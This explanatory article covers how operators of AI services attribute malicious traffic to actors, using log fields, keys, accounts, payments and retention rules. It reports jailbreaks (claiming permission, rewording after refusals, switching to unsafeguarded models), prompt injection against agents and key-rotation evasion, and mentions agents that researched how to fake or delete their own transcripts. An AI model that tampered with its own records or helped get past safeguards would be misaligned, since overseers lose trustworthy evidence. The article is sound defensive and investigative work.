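# Attributing attacks on AI systems to actors from logs

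## What does it mean to attribute an attack on an AI system?

Attributing an attack means finding out who is responsible for it. In computer security, attribution ranges from tracing a connection back to one machine to publicly accusing a government. Companies that run AI services, called operators here, now do this work too. They let people and programs send requests to a model, and they log the requests and the model's responses. When some of those requests turn out to be malicious, the operator has the logs but usually no name it can trust. It has to work out which requests came from the same actor (the person or group responsible for them, whether or not their identity is known) and then, if it matters, who that actor is.

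### The kinds of hostile traffic

Hostile traffic to an AI service falls into five broad kinds, which differ in how closely the account recorded in the log is connected to the attacker.

In a jailbreak, a user words requests to get past the model's safeguards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a user who was building a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and who responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. Other users have the model write malware, phishing emails or fake news to use against third parties, who are outside the service and may never learn that a model was involved.

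Bulk extraction aims instead to collect a model's outputs for training another model. This kind of training is called distillation, and it is illicit when done covertly and against the provider's terms. In the largest such campaign it has measured, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, spread over thousands of fraudulent accounts. A single one of these exchanges can look like ordinary programming work.

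With stolen access, the attacker uses someone else's credential, such as a password or an API key (a string of characters that lets a program use the service), so the account in the log belongs to a victim. With planted instructions, or prompt injection, the attacker hides commands in a web page, email or file that a deployed agent (a model that acts through tools) will later read. The requests then come from the agent's innocent owner, and the attacker may have no account with the operator.

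*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on threats to systems built on language models, notes that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. This causes problems for attribution, because a jailbreaker sends the requests, while an injector gets someone else's software to send them.

One actor can also carry out several kinds of attack in a row. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who obtained an AI vendor's keys by planting instructions in its testing environment, then used the keys to go on attacking the vendor and other targets.

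### The ladder of attribution

A single log entry is far from enough to identify an attacker, as an invented example shows. An operator's filters flag one request for a script that will try leaked passwords on a ferry company's staff login page. The operator knows what the request said and when it was sent, but not whether it was malicious, since a security tester hired by the company might ask for the same thing.

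The next level of attribution is the session, one continuous run of requests. Earlier in this session the user pasted in a draft ransom note, which rules out a hired tester. The credential then leads to an account that a veterinary clinic opened two years ago. The operator can be almost certain of that and still know almost nothing about the attacker, because somebody has copied the clinic's key. The only sign of the copying is in the account's history, where requests about ferries follow two years of appointment reminders.

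By comparing accounts, the operator can attribute an attack to a cluster, a set of accounts or sessions that it has linked to one supposed actor. Eleven other accounts use the same odd folder names and the same long instruction file, and each becomes active shortly after the operator blocks another. This is decent evidence of a single actor. It would be weaker if the instruction file came from a toolkit that anyone can download, since two strangers using it would look alike. Grouping them in one cluster would be a false merge. The opposite mistake, dividing one actor among several clusters, is a false split.

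So far the operator has needed only its own records, but it needs outside information to identify the person typing for the attacker. Suppose one session contains an error message with the user name "dvoss", and a public profile shows that a programmer called D. Voss uses that handle elsewhere. Voss may have typed the requests, or someone else may have borrowed the laptop or planted the name for investigators to find.

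Voss works for a small security contractor, so the attack may also be attributable to an organisation. Whether the contractor ordered the work or Voss was moonlighting depends on who instructed and paid Voss, and the twelve accounts contain no direct evidence of that. The contractor may also have had a sponsor. Its biggest client is a foreign ministry that has quarrelled with the ferry company's home country. That motive is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that the ministry ordered the attack. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on state-backed intrusions, treats this arrangement as a central difficulty because states can hide their part in an attack by delegating it to non-state agents.

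At the sponsor rung, attribution becomes partly a legal question. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two routes in international law for attributing an attack to a state. If the attackers are an organ of the state, such as a military cyber command, their conduct counts as the state's own. If they are private, the state must have had "effective control" of the operation. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that even financing, equipping, choosing targets and planning were not enough to meet this test. So even if the ministry had paid Voss's employer for the whole operation, the payment alone would not meet it.

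Attribution becomes less certain with each step up from the request. Suppose each of the six steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, provided the step below it is right. The chance that all six are right is then 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. An operator that is sure of its cluster misleads readers if it reports the sponsor with the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that each rung rests only on the one beneath, but real investigations are less orderly. An outside tip may identify an organisation before investigators have finished analysing the accounts. Investigators may also establish one rung and never establish another. Anthropic traced a network of some 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles. For state operations, Malik and colleagues distinguish whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded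 the deployment, and argue that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Their example is NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. In their view, a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers settles the first question, but the chain of command that authorised the malware's spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented.

Levels of attribution were already in use before AI services needed them. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's scenario, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. A Chinese citizen in Greece, who belongs to a Russian crime group, controls her computer. The head of that group recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer, who complained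 about the American facility but never mentioned hacking. Even with all these facts known, it is hard to say who is responsible.

### Linkage and identification

Up to the level of the cluster, the operator is judging whether two sessions or accounts belong to the same actor, whoever that is (linkage). From the level of the person at the keyboard upwards, it is judging which person, company or state body the actor is (identification).

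Linkage can be done without identifying an actor. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) studies attacks spread over several AI agents inside one organisation, all behind a gateway, a layer through which every request to the agents passes. For each session, the gateway records which agent handled it, the user's prompt, the ordered trace of the agent's tool use, and the time of arrival. A campaign is a hidden subset of the sessions that comes from a single outside adversary "whose identity is unobserved". The task is either to score each pair of sessions by how strongly they seem to belong together or to divide all the sessions into groups, without naming the adversary. The grouping can also include sessions that no filter would have flagged individually, so linkage helps to find attacks as well as to sort them.

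Lin's first lesson of the subject is that how much an operator needs to establish about an attacker depends on what it wants to do. To warn the clinic that someone has its key, the operator only needs to identify the account. To ban an actor, it needs to link the accounts that the actor uses. Anthropic removed a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in which one actor rotated through 29 accounts. It expected the actor to try again and built detection around the operation's habits. That detection would work just as well if nobody had found out which district the actor lived in. It also doesn't depend on whether the political party that the stories favoured was involved, and Anthropic found no proof that it was. An operator can also share indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others check for the same attacker, without knowing the attacker's name.

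A lawsuit or sanction, though, has to name a particular party. A ban can also depend on identification. To counter illicit distillation, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation so that it can ban the whole organisation at once instead of one account at a time. A mistaken attribution would shut out people who had nothing to do with the traffic.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

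The best-known general account of attribution is Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014). They argue against three common assumptions: that the internet's design makes attribution a nearly insoluble technical problem, that a case is either solved or unsolved, and that evidence needs no interpretation once it is found. They describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three layers. The technical layer covers how the attack worked. The operational layer covers what the attack was, meaning its overall design and the attacker's profile. The strategic layer covers who did it and why.

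In the ferry case, the password script and the copied key belong to the technical layer. The twelve accounts, and what the actor must have known beforehand, belong to the operational layer. The contractor, the ministry and their motives belong to the strategic layer. Uncertainty tends to grow with each layer because the questions get broader and there are fewer physical traces to help answer them. Forensic evidence can show how an intruder got in, but analysts have to treat a motive as a hypothesis and test it against other explanations.

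Attribution at the upper layers benefits from a wider "aperture", Rid and Buchanan's term for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. In the Moonlight Maze intrusions into US government networks, discovered in 1998, investigators added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they used to check whether communications equipment had been installed recently. They then attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In 2014, a private researcher used open sources to tie the online handle "cpyy" to a man through registration data, and the man to a Chinese military unit through photographs in an online album. Other security firms were sceptical of this sort of research into personas.

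Rid and Buchanan's three layers of attribution have no fixed order, and a suspicion at the top layer can direct the technical work below. How far an investigation goes depends on the stakes, since the damage usually determines how much money and time it gets. They therefore say that attribution "is what states make of it". They think only states can gather a wide enough range of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, which suggests that a company with only a set of logs could not.

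Rid and Buchanan also hold that no technical routine can fully automate or quantify attribution. They would probably dislike the 53 percent above, because they warn that formal models can conceal a lack of insight. Later researchers have favored more automation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) calls expert analysis invaluable but says it introduces subjectivity and possible bias, and does not scale. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that takes a query about an incident, retrieves material from past threat reports, and returns an attribution with a written justification. The paper reports gains in both accuracy and explanation. This is weaker evidence against Rid and Buchanan than it might seem, because a system that works from past reports relies on identifications human analysts have already made, and inherits their errors. Automation is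 better suited to linkage, which involves comparing sessions. Determining whether a ministry gave an order still requires finding the right source and judging it.

### What is peculiar to AI services

Rid and Buchanan describe how investigators work backwards from a breached machine to what the intruder wanted. They count the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", found in the code of one espionage operation, as a useful find, and add that strong encryption is making forensic work harder. The operator of an AI service can often read the user's aim in plain words, because the user had to explain the job to the model. People are careless in such explanations. Anthropic found that users working for Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but then repeatedly named their institutions and roles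 in conversation.

An AI system's operator usually cannot examine the attacker's machine or the victim's. If a user copies out a finished script and runs it elsewhere, the logs contain the script but don't record what it did. Anthropic says that it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. It then depends on public reporting and other companies' data.

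The content also includes only what users chose to write. The Malaysian platform's own dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify. Sometimes nothing in the text suggests harm. A network of fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, under standing instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app. The fraud lay in the payments and in what customers believed about the people they were talking to, and neither was visible in the exchanges.

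AI has also made an attack's sophistication a weaker clue to who carried it out. Rid and Buchanan reasoned that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required so much knowledge and testing that few governments and no private group could have built it. Anthropic now reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. One of its cases is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who worked with stolen keys and broke into at least 14 organisations.

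## What do the logs record, and what is missing from them?

An operator typically logs one record per request, so an investigator has to reconstruct a long session from dozens of records. How much the investigator can prove from a record depends on where each field came from. The operator knows some fields first-hand and copies others from what the sender supplied.

### One request, field by field

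The record below is an invented example from the ferry case, in which someone used a copy of a veterinary clinic's key. Several of its fields follow Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models. Web servers commonly log the rest.

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 02:17:43 UTC | When the request reached the operator |
| Request ID | req-7f3a91 | The operator's own number for this request |
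| Account | Hollins Veterinary Clinic | The customer that pays |
| Key | "reminders", ending Q4xz | Which of the account's credentials the sender presented |
| Source address | 203.0.113.24 | Where the connection came from |
| Client software | Python library on Linux | The sending program's description of itself |
| End-user identifier | empty | The customer's code for the person it is serving |
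| Model | a coding model | Which model answered |
| Prompt | 31 earlier turns, then "add a progress bar to the login script" | The text sent, or a hash of it |
| Response | 140 lines of code | The text returned, or a hash of it |
| Tool calls | write file, run command | Actions that the model asked for |
| Token counts | 18,412 in, 1,306 out | Length of the text, in words and pieces of words |
| Safety flag | cyber, medium | An automated judgement of the request's risk |

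The operator can be sure which account and key a request used because it issued both, but neither identifies the person using them. It can be less sure of the client software, because the sending program supplies that information and can falsify it.

The prompt field holds the earlier turns of a conversation as well as the latest message, because Anthropic's API is stateless and the client resends those turns with every request. The last record of a session may therefore contain nearly the whole session. But the client also supplies the turns attributed to the model, so an investigator should check them against the responses logged at the time before treating them as the model's words. The invented record has no session number either, but the operator can rebuild the session by looking for prompts that begin with the full text of an earlier prompt.

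With most tools, the model only requests an action. The client's software carries it out and may send back a result. The operator's log therefore contains the model's request and any result the client reported, which is weaker evidence than a direct record of the action. For tools that the operator runs, such as web search, the log is first-hand.

Token counts are crude but useful. The clinic's appointment reminders might take 200 tokens each, so an 18,000-token request at two in the morning stands out even if its text is no longer available.

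Some operators store a hash instead of the text. A hash is a short string computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and recovering the text from it is impractical. Operators can use hashes to find identical prompts in two accounts without storing the prompts themselves. Hashes can't be used to find near-copies, since changing one comma changes the whole hash. This is a serious limit because some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through.

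### Four views of the same request

Several companies may handle a request before a model answers it, and each logs a different part. Suppose an employee of a hotel chain asks an AI agent to sort invoices, and one invoice contains planted instructions. The agent's requests pass through the hotel chain's gateway to a software company whose application the chain has bought. The application calls a model through a cloud platform, which resells the model for its developer.

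| Party | What it can log | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel's gateway | The employee, the agent, the invoice and the order of tool use | Traffic from any other organisation |
| Application builder | The hotel's login and subscription, and its other customers' use of the application | What the agent did outside the application |
| Cloud platform | The builder's account, key and server address, with prompts and responses if it retains them | The hotel and the employee |
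| Model developer | Between nothing and what the cloud platform has, depending on the contract | The hotel, the employee and often the text |

Only the gateway's log is likely to show that the agent opened the invoice just before it misbehaved. The gateway can also attach names to requests. In an example from Cloudflare, which sells such a gateway, each request carries a user name and a team number. But a gateway doesn't record what an employee does through a private account on a phone.

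The source address no longer distinguishes between an application's users once their requests pass through its server. The server makes the call to the cloud platform, so the platform logs the server's address for all of them.

Whether the model's developer gets any logs depends on the product the customer bought. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon processes it for Claude on Bedrock. Google Cloud offers both arrangements. An actor who uses the same model through three of these channels therefore leaves evidence with several companies, and no company's own logs show the whole campaign.

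### End-user identifiers

An application builder can send the model provider a code for each user along with the request. OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. It is a stable string chosen by the builder, normally a hash of the user name or email address, that lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. They don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so the builder has to send the same value each time. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session ID instead, but one person will look like several if they get a new ID on each visit.

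Anthropic's request format has an optional field for the same purpose, and Anthropic may use its contents to help detect abuse. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a newer feature, still in beta, that lets a builder register an end user, or a company to which it resells Claude, and then attach the profile's ID to requests. The profile can include a country, a hashed email address and the date the user signed up. All of these are optional, and Anthropic does not verify them.

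Without an identifier for each user, thousands of people using one application can appear in the developer's log as a single customer. If one of them is attacking a ferry company, the developer can see that the application is producing malicious requests but may not be able to separate that person's sessions from everyone else's, so any cutoff affects the whole application. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly trigger its high-risk thresholds, and cuts off their access to the model if the requests continue for a set time, usually seven days. With identifiers, it can block only the user responsible.

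Identifiers are only as reliable as the builder's own accounts. Someone who signs up to the application again gets a new identifier, and a dishonest builder can invent them. Identifiers are also poor evidence for linking a user across applications, because two builders who hash the same email address will send the same string only if they use the same method, and neither company's documentation prescribes one.

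### How long the records last

Providers commonly keep prompts and responses for 30 days. As of late 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gave the same period for its API in November 2025, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator, also gave 30 days for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, and said that OpenAI could not access the data.

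Retention time also varies by feature. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for its audio transcription service, but it keeps conversations stored through its Conversations API until someone deletes them. An investigator may find an old conversation there long after the ordinary logs are gone.

Some customers, often for privacy reasons, have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Anthropic restricted this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, is visible only when Anthropic's systems can examine many requests together. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of retention for these models on every platform that offers them, although with Bedrock the data stays in Amazon's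 cloud. Its *Covered Models* list includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9, 2026. Anthropic has since softened the rule by letting eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, while it phases in a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. This works well when the customer is the victim of a stolen key,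 but if the customer is the attacker, the attacker holds the evidence. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after notifying them in writing, to investigate severe risks.

Zero retention still leaves some records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests by risk. Zero retention also doesn't affect the audit logs OpenAI offers customers, which record administrative changes such as who created a key. Such a log could show when the veterinary clinic's key was created, but not what requests were made with it.

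Suppose the ferry company discovers in September that someone got into its systems in May. Under a 30-day rule, the text of the request in the table was due for deletion on June 13. If a filter flagged the request at the time, the operator may have kept it. The harmless-looking requests around it are probably gone, along with those from any linked account that was never flagged. The surviving records therefore make the traffic look more alarming than it did as a whole. An odd folder name that recurs in two flagged sessions is good evidence of a single actor only if it was rare among ordinary users, and the operator can't check this once it has deleted the ordinary traffic. It can avoid this problem by saving measurements, such as how common certain traits are, before it deletes the text.

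### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require longer retention, but only for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems used for recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

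These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, they will help with few of the attacks described here. A general chat or coding service is not high-risk just because a criminal could misuse it, so the six-month minimum would not cover the request for the ferry script. Article 12 is also meant for finding faults and monitoring a system's operation, and it doesn't generally require source addresses or credentials. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced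 a match and the people who checked the result.

### Gaps, clocks and alterations

A gap in a log can mean that nothing happened, that nobody recorded what happened, or that the actor went elsewhere. In one case described by Talos, Cisco's security research group, a model refused to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, and the actor switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. The log kept by the first model's operator might show only some failed attempts and no further entries, much like the log of an attacker who gave up.

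Clocks that disagree cause subtler errors when an investigator combines logs from two organisations. Suppose the hotel's gateway clock runs 90 seconds fast. It records that the agent opened the invoice at 10:04:10, when the true time was 10:02:40. The cloud platform, whose clock is right, records a suspicious tool call at 10:03:25. In the combined logs, the agent appears to have misbehaved before it opened the invoice, so the investigator suspects the employee instead of the person who planted the instructions.

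Investigators can measure the difference between two systems' clocks by finding a request that appears in both logs. If the gateway recorded sending it at 10:04:52 and the platform recorded receiving it at 10:03:22, the gateway's clock is ahead by 90 seconds plus the time the request spent in transit. Matching the two entries requires an ID that both sides have kept. OpenAI tells customers to preserve request IDs, response IDs and tool calls when its monitoring stops one of their agents.

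Someone may also have altered the log. An intruder who controls a machine can edit its files, and AI agents may try to as well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents in one incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. A common defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link, unless the intruder recalculates them all. Someone else must hold a copy of a recent hash to detect the recalculation. Copies of the same request held by different companies offer similar protection, because an intruder would have to change them all.

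Even a complete, unaltered log can record several people's activity under one identifier. Eight employees of a small firm may share one key, and a relay can send many strangers' requests through one account. The activity may also come from different people at different times. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who ran a copied installation of Claude that had previously belonged to a software developer. An analyst who assumed that one person had used the installation might have attributed the developer's skills and habits to the attacker.

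### Logs left on the attacker's machine

Coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, often keep their own logs there. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, catalogued the files left by Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. These files can include conversations, timestamps, project names, file paths and account details such as an email address, and may also contain the output of commands the agent ran. Unlike the operator's log, they can be stored alongside the finished tools and whatever the attacker stole with those tools.

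In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of such files from people it judged to be mostly malicious. Talos told Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Talos describes the collection as significant but gives no total. Its cases include five sessions about a bulk-mail operation, 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking security tester, and two very long sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions between them.

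Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities. It found that the models' safeguards gave little protection, since most actors got what they wanted by claiming to have permission. The actors' skill mattered more than the safeguards. Experts built sophisticated attack platforms, while novices ended up with tools they could barely maintain. These results come only from people who carelessly left their files exposed, so they may not hold for more disciplined attackers.

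The files contained many clues to the actors' identities. In one set, the folder paths included a user name. Another actor wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish, which Talos took as strong evidence of a Turkish speaker and weaker evidence of someone living in Türkiye. It warned that language alone establishes neither nationality nor location. In the bulk-mail case, Talos went beyond the logs and used blog posts from 2009 to 2011 and a domain's registration records to connect the operation to an earlier one.

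It was often harder to establish what the actors had done. In the bulk-mail sessions, a model drafted a political-themed advertising campaign, but the sessions do not show whether anyone sent it. Talos recovered no conversations from a French-speaking actor who harvested passwords and keys from vulnerable servers, and worked from instruction files, tools and output instead. The Turkish speaker also ran a network of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency. Payment records confirm that the network earned money, but the conversations do not show that the model helped build it. The Portuguese speaker may have been a legitimate consultant for part of the time. The files included test spreadsheets and a security company's report, but also evidence of password attacks on a server that the actor had acknowledged did not belong to the target.

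According to Axios, some of the actors also appeared to be using compromised business accounts. For those sessions, the operator's log would contain the name of the business whose account was stolen, while files on the attacker's machine could contain the attacker's own notes. An investigator who obtained those files could match them to the log by their prompts and times, if the operator had not yet deleted the log.

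## What do keys, accounts and payments show about the actor?

The simplest way to link two accounts is to find the same string in both, such as a phone number or a card number. An exact match needs no judgement about style or behaviour, and an operator can search millions of accounts for one. An identifier is less useful if the actor can easily replace it, because using a new one for each account makes one actor look like several (a false split). It is also less useful if unconnected people often share it, because their accounts can then be mistaken for one actor's (a false merge). The ratings below are rough.

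| Identifier | Cost of replacing it | Innocent sharing | Weight of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Nothing for the account's owner | Common among colleagues and users of one app | Strong for the account, weak for the person |
| Email address | Nothing, or a few dollars | Rare, apart from office inboxes | Strong, but easy to avoid |
| Phone number | Cents to a few dollars | Families, small offices, rented numbers | Moderate |
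| Payment card | Low if virtual or stolen, higher if in the actor's own name | Common in families and firms | Moderate |
| Recovery address | Nothing, but the actor must keep control of it | Some, mostly through IT staff | Moderate to strong |
| Identity document | High for the actor's own, lower for someone else's | Very rare | Strong for the person who presented it |

Phone numbers can be cheap to replace. Many sites text a code to each new user, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to such codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $0.26 per verification in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan for the year to July 2025. At the US price, 300 verifications cost $78. Platforms can often recognise and block the cheapest numbers, which are virtual, but a number on a physical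 SIM card looks like an ordinary user's.

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new user needs a phone number only to create a first API key, so many ChatGPT accounts have no number to match. One number can verify at most three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Three accounts with the same number may belong to one person, a family, or three customers of the same SIM vendor. OpenAI removes the number 30 days after a user permanently deletes a ChatGPT account, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules.

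A payment card can be better evidence of who the actor is, since a bank has usually checked who holds it. But one bank account can issue many virtual card numbers, and a stolen card identifies its owner, who is another victim. Payment can also go through a middleman. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes services that take cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an account with an AI provider, so the payment can be traced only to the service. Many free tiers need no payment, only an email address, which can be disposable.

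A service uses a recovery address to contact a user who is locked out. An actor who signs up with throwaway addresses may still give one lasting address for recovery, because losing it could mean losing the accounts. This shared address can link the accounts, but often only the email provider has it. A shared address also doesn't prove that one person uses all the accounts. For example, a technician who set up computers for a dozen veterinary clinics may have entered her own address for all of them.

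### A valid key shows access

A valid key shows that the sender had a copy of it, but not how the sender got it. Thousands of people have copies of some keys. Fishbein searched files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and found 647 keys for AI services, mostly in Android apps whose developers had included the key in the app. Every phone running such an app may send the same key, so requests from a thousand source addresses with one key don't necessarily mean that someone stole it. About 99.5 percent of the keys no longer worked when Fishbein tested them, probably because providers search the same files and cancel the keys they find.

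Thieves also take session tokens, the strings that keep a browser logged in. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers and that was released on Telegram on August 2, 2026. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the computers, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. A thief who reuses a working token skips the password and any second check. The operator's log may then show the victim's session continuing from a new location, with no login by the thief.

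Theft of model access was already a business in 2024, when the security company Sysdig named it "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported 61,000 requests in three hours on stolen cloud credentials. About 95 percent of the prompts it analysed were role-play, so most thieves apparently wanted free entertainment. Others resold access, as did Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft later took to court. One thief, whose stolen credential identified only the victim, pasted in a university project with names in it, which let Sysdig place the writer at a university in Russia.

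By 2026, attackers were running whole intrusions on other people's keys. According to Anthropic, they gain something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the operator's records link the activity to the key's legitimate owner.

The French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software found keys that their owners had left exposed, tested them and rotated requests among them, so the attack traffic blended with the owners' own. An investigator looking at any one account would have seen a fraction of the campaign, mixed with the owner's ordinary work. Anthropic does not say how long any single key lasted.

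Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards, hosted on a domain that imitated the French national police. In the records, all of this appears to be the work of the key's owner. The use of the same key is good evidence that these activities are connected, but the affiliates appeared to have their own tools and ways of working. If they shared the key, it links them as a group but can't show which of them made a given request.

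GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who stole an AI vendor's keys, automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones. This could leave a useful trace, since work that stops in one account would resume in another, perhaps within minutes. However, the operator can see this only if both accounts are on its own service, and the stolen keys came from several AI providers.

### Separating the thief from the owner

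An operator that suspects someone has copied a key has to decide which requests came from the owner. In the ferry case, suppose 2,000 requests used the veterinary clinic's key in the first two weeks of May. The operator can start with traffic from before the suspected theft to learn what is normal for the clinic. The clinic's web server sends its requests for appointment reminders from one address, during opening hours, to a small, cheap model.

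Of the 2,000 requests, 1,700 fit this pattern and 300 came from other addresses. A new address is a reasonable place to start looking, and Okta's product re-examines a login session when its address or device changes. But the tools that thieves use to replay stolen sessions often let them choose a proxy, a machine that passes on their traffic, to make the connection appear to come from a plausible place. A thief who has broken into the clinic's server could also send requests from the clinic's own address. Owners can also appear at new addresses, because they move around or rent cloud servers whose addresses change.

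The operator then checks the times of the 300 requests and finds that 260 arrived between 1 and 5 a.m. and 40 in the early evening. Clinics are usually closed at night, but many businesses run scheduled jobs then. All 260 night-time requests went to a coding model that the clinic had never used. In 2024, Sysdig saw attackers on stolen cloud accounts go further and try to switch on models that the victim had not enabled.

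A jump in usage is sometimes the first sign that a key has been stolen. Okta mentions a software architect who received a surprise bill for $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Rotating through many keys makes the jump much harder to spot. A thief who spreads 3,000 requests a day over 30 keys adds 100 to each. That nearly doubles the traffic at the clinic, which normally sends about 120 requests a day, but at a software company that sends 5,000 it is a 2 percent rise, too small to notice.

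The task is usually the best evidence of who sent a request, if the operator still has the text. The night-time requests concern a ferry company's login page. The 40 evening requests ask for help with a newsletter about ticks, and came from the practice manager, who had copied the key onto her laptop at home. An operator that relied on addresses alone would have counted her as part of the attack. Operators can also sort whole sessions at once, so that a harmless-looking request for a progress bar is grouped with the ransom note before it.

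The clinic can check the result because its server should have a record of the requests it sent, which the operator can match to its own logs by request ID. Any unmatched requests came from the thief or from staff using the key elsewhere. The operator can then give the clinic a new key and watch the old one, which should now carry only requests from the thief and from any program that someone forgot to update. However, the thief can go on attacking people for as long as the old key works.

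This approach works well for a clinic, whose habits are regular, but badly for a technology company whose engineers use several models at all hours and test their own software for weaknesses. The ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020 both took keys from businesses in or close to the software industry. If the key was new when the thief copied it, or the older records have expired, there may be no records from before the theft to compare against. On some cloud accounts, a thief with enough access can also turn off prompt logging. Sysdig saw this happen in 2024, and the remaining records included which model each request had used but not the text of the request.

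Even a perfect separation of the owner's requests from the rest does not show how many people sent the rest. Criminals sell stolen logins through brokers, with customer support and bulk discounts according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, and several buyers may use the same login. The operator should therefore check whether the remaining requests came from more than one thief.

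### The trade in ready-made accounts

An actor who doesn't want to steal an account can buy one that somebody else created. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* mainly covers an AI video service that offered free trials. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports over 105,000 attempts to sign up for it in one month, from 251 addresses. (The technical post gives a start date in June 2023, apparently a misprint for 2026.) That is about 420 attempts per address, far more than a household would make. Many used disposable email domains. But the most common domain was qq.com, a Chinese email service with a huge number of ordinary users, so the domain alone is weak evidence about any one account.

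These were attempts, and Okta does not say how many of them created accounts. Advertisements also exaggerate the supply. One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account on the video service for $40, and argued that it would last longer than a hacked one because the owner of a hacked account might get it shut down. The seller had a history of cheating customers, and falsely promised that the trial would turn into a paid membership.

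Still, the market is broad. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) surveyed shops that advertised accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Cursor, and one that listed Amazon cloud accounts at $30 to $70. Older accounts cost more because they get past checks aimed at new ones. One shop asked $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. Since anyone can buy an account with two years of history, that history is not a reliable sign of good faith.

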